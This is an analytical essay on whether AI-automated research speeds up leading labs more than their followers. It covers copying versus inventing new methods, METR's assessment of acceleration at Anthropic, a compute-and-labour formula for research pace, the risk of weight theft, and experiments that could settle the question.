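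The failures in the newer studies suggest one way that copying could be easier than inventing. Kirgis and colleagues' agents thought of plausible ideas but abandoned them after weak tests. A copier who knows that an idea worked has a reason to keep going when the first experiments fail. But Fable 5.1 seems to have known about SDPO and abandoned it anyway, so this knowledge doesn't always help.

If agents remain better at engineering than at deciding what to try, copiers could gain a great deal. Suppose a new method takes the leader five months of deciding what to try and five months of engineering. A copier who knows what worked needs only the five months of engineering, half the leader's time. If agents make engineering ten times as fast, the leader needs 5.5 months and the copier half a month, or 9 percent as long. If agents then make the deciding ten times as fast too, the leader needs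 one month and the copier still needs half a month, so the copier loses the relative advantage it gained from partial automation. The example leaves out the final training run, which both have to wait for.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found signs that AI research is still only partly automated. Its November 2026 update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement as well as coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work. But when the models designed new tests for AI models, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

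### How much faster the laboratories have become

The speed-up inside the leading companies is harder to judge, because the companies control most of the evidence. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

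Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". The acceleration is also much less obvious in the models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. If released models don't show the acceleration, the lags between public models could stay the same for some time after the leader had begun to pull away.

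Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. Suppose that better algorithms and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

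pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments doesn't increase, tripling the pace of research takes nine times as much labour. Cotra very tentatively suggests a figure of about ten, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's own staff estimate their speed-up at about twelve times.

By the same formula, automation could hurt a follower that is short of chips. Suppose it has as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute. While people do the research, its algorithms improve at √(1 × 0.1), or 32 percent, of the leader's pace. Once agents do all the research, labour depends on chips too. If the follower's agents are as good as the leader's, a tenth of the compute provides a tenth of the labour, and the pace falls to √(0.1 × 0.1), or 10 percent. To return to 32 percent, the follower would need agents that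 did ten times as much work per chip as the leader's. This calculation leaves out what the follower gains by copying, but it suggests that skilled people would no longer make up for missing hardware as they did at DeepSeek.

The need for experiments or human judgement may limit the leader's speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent acceleration, but thinks the shortage could still matter later. Agents may also leave some tasks to people. If agents did half the work a hundred times as fast and people did the other half at the old speed, the whole project would go only about twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, make this point about bottlenecks and think faster progress on narrow, easily checked tasks won't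 be enough for explosive progress.

Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of how much AI speeds up its work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two reports, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader than the October report did.

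In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though Anthropic should have pulled away if it had doubled its pace and Google had not. Google credited extra compute and investment for Argon's score, so it may have bought the progress that Anthropic got from automation. Anthropic's advantage may also be in models it hasn't released.

OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, here OpenAI's own code, before post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that across 13 models the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. We can't tell from the loss alone whether AI researchers, more compute or better data caused the change. The loss also doesn't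 measure what a model learns in post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

### Whether an AI's improvements would work elsewhere

Even if a rival found out how the leader's AI had improved itself, the improvement might not work on the rival's system. Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in his debate with Hanson. A modern AI might adapt its training to its own weights, data and tools in ways that no one understood. Alternatively, AI might do research much as people do, and its discoveries would then spread between companies as human discoveries have.

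So far the evidence fits the second expectation better. The changes that won Prime Intellect's speedrun resembled published methods, and Sol's small gain in InnovationEval also came from earlier work. People working on the NanoGPT speedrun invented Muon, a way of adjusting a model's weights during training, and other developers have since found it useful for much larger models, according to Zhao and colleagues. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it too thinks rivals could use what it knows. But today's agents mostly recombine known methods, so their work is a poor guide to what a much more inventive AI would produce.

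A poorer rival could also understand an improvement but gain nothing from it, because it couldn't afford a large enough training run. Davidson raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, with some methods helping only in larger runs.

A thief who took the weights of the leader's research AI would avoid the problem of transfer, because the AI could keep improving itself on the thief's machines. Lifland and colleagues expect an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They think that if somebody trains one that soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and might steal the weights. With fewer chips, the thief would run fewer copies of the AI than the leader, but it would no longer need people as good as the leader's.

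### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful experiment would have the same agents try to match a series of new methods on the same budget, either with no help, knowing only that a better method existed, or with a description of it. If agents achieved 15 percent of the gain human researchers had made without help and 60 percent with a description, the leader's ideas would help a copier a lot. If later agents achieved 20 and 95 percent, copying would have become almost automatic while inventing still needed people. If they achieved 80 and 90 percent, rivals would hardly need the leader's ideas, so secrecy would protect the leader much less and compute would matter more.

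The experiment should include the best open-weight agents, because followers can count on having them. It would also need many methods published after the agents' training data ends, and budgets long enough to show whether an agent eventually succeeds.

Even that wouldn't show how far ahead the leader is, which would require comparing unreleased models. An assessor with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could record when each laboratory first had a model of a given ability, and publish only the lags between them. The laboratories would have to use the same private tests, since OpenAI's loss on its own code can't be compared with another company's loss on different text. They would also have to give up some secrecy. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that even publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

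If followers' unreleased models went from two months behind the leader's to six, while their public models stayed three months behind, automated research would probably be helping the leader more than its followers. The assessor would also need to know how much compute each laboratory had added over that period, since a difference in compute could be a simpler explanation.
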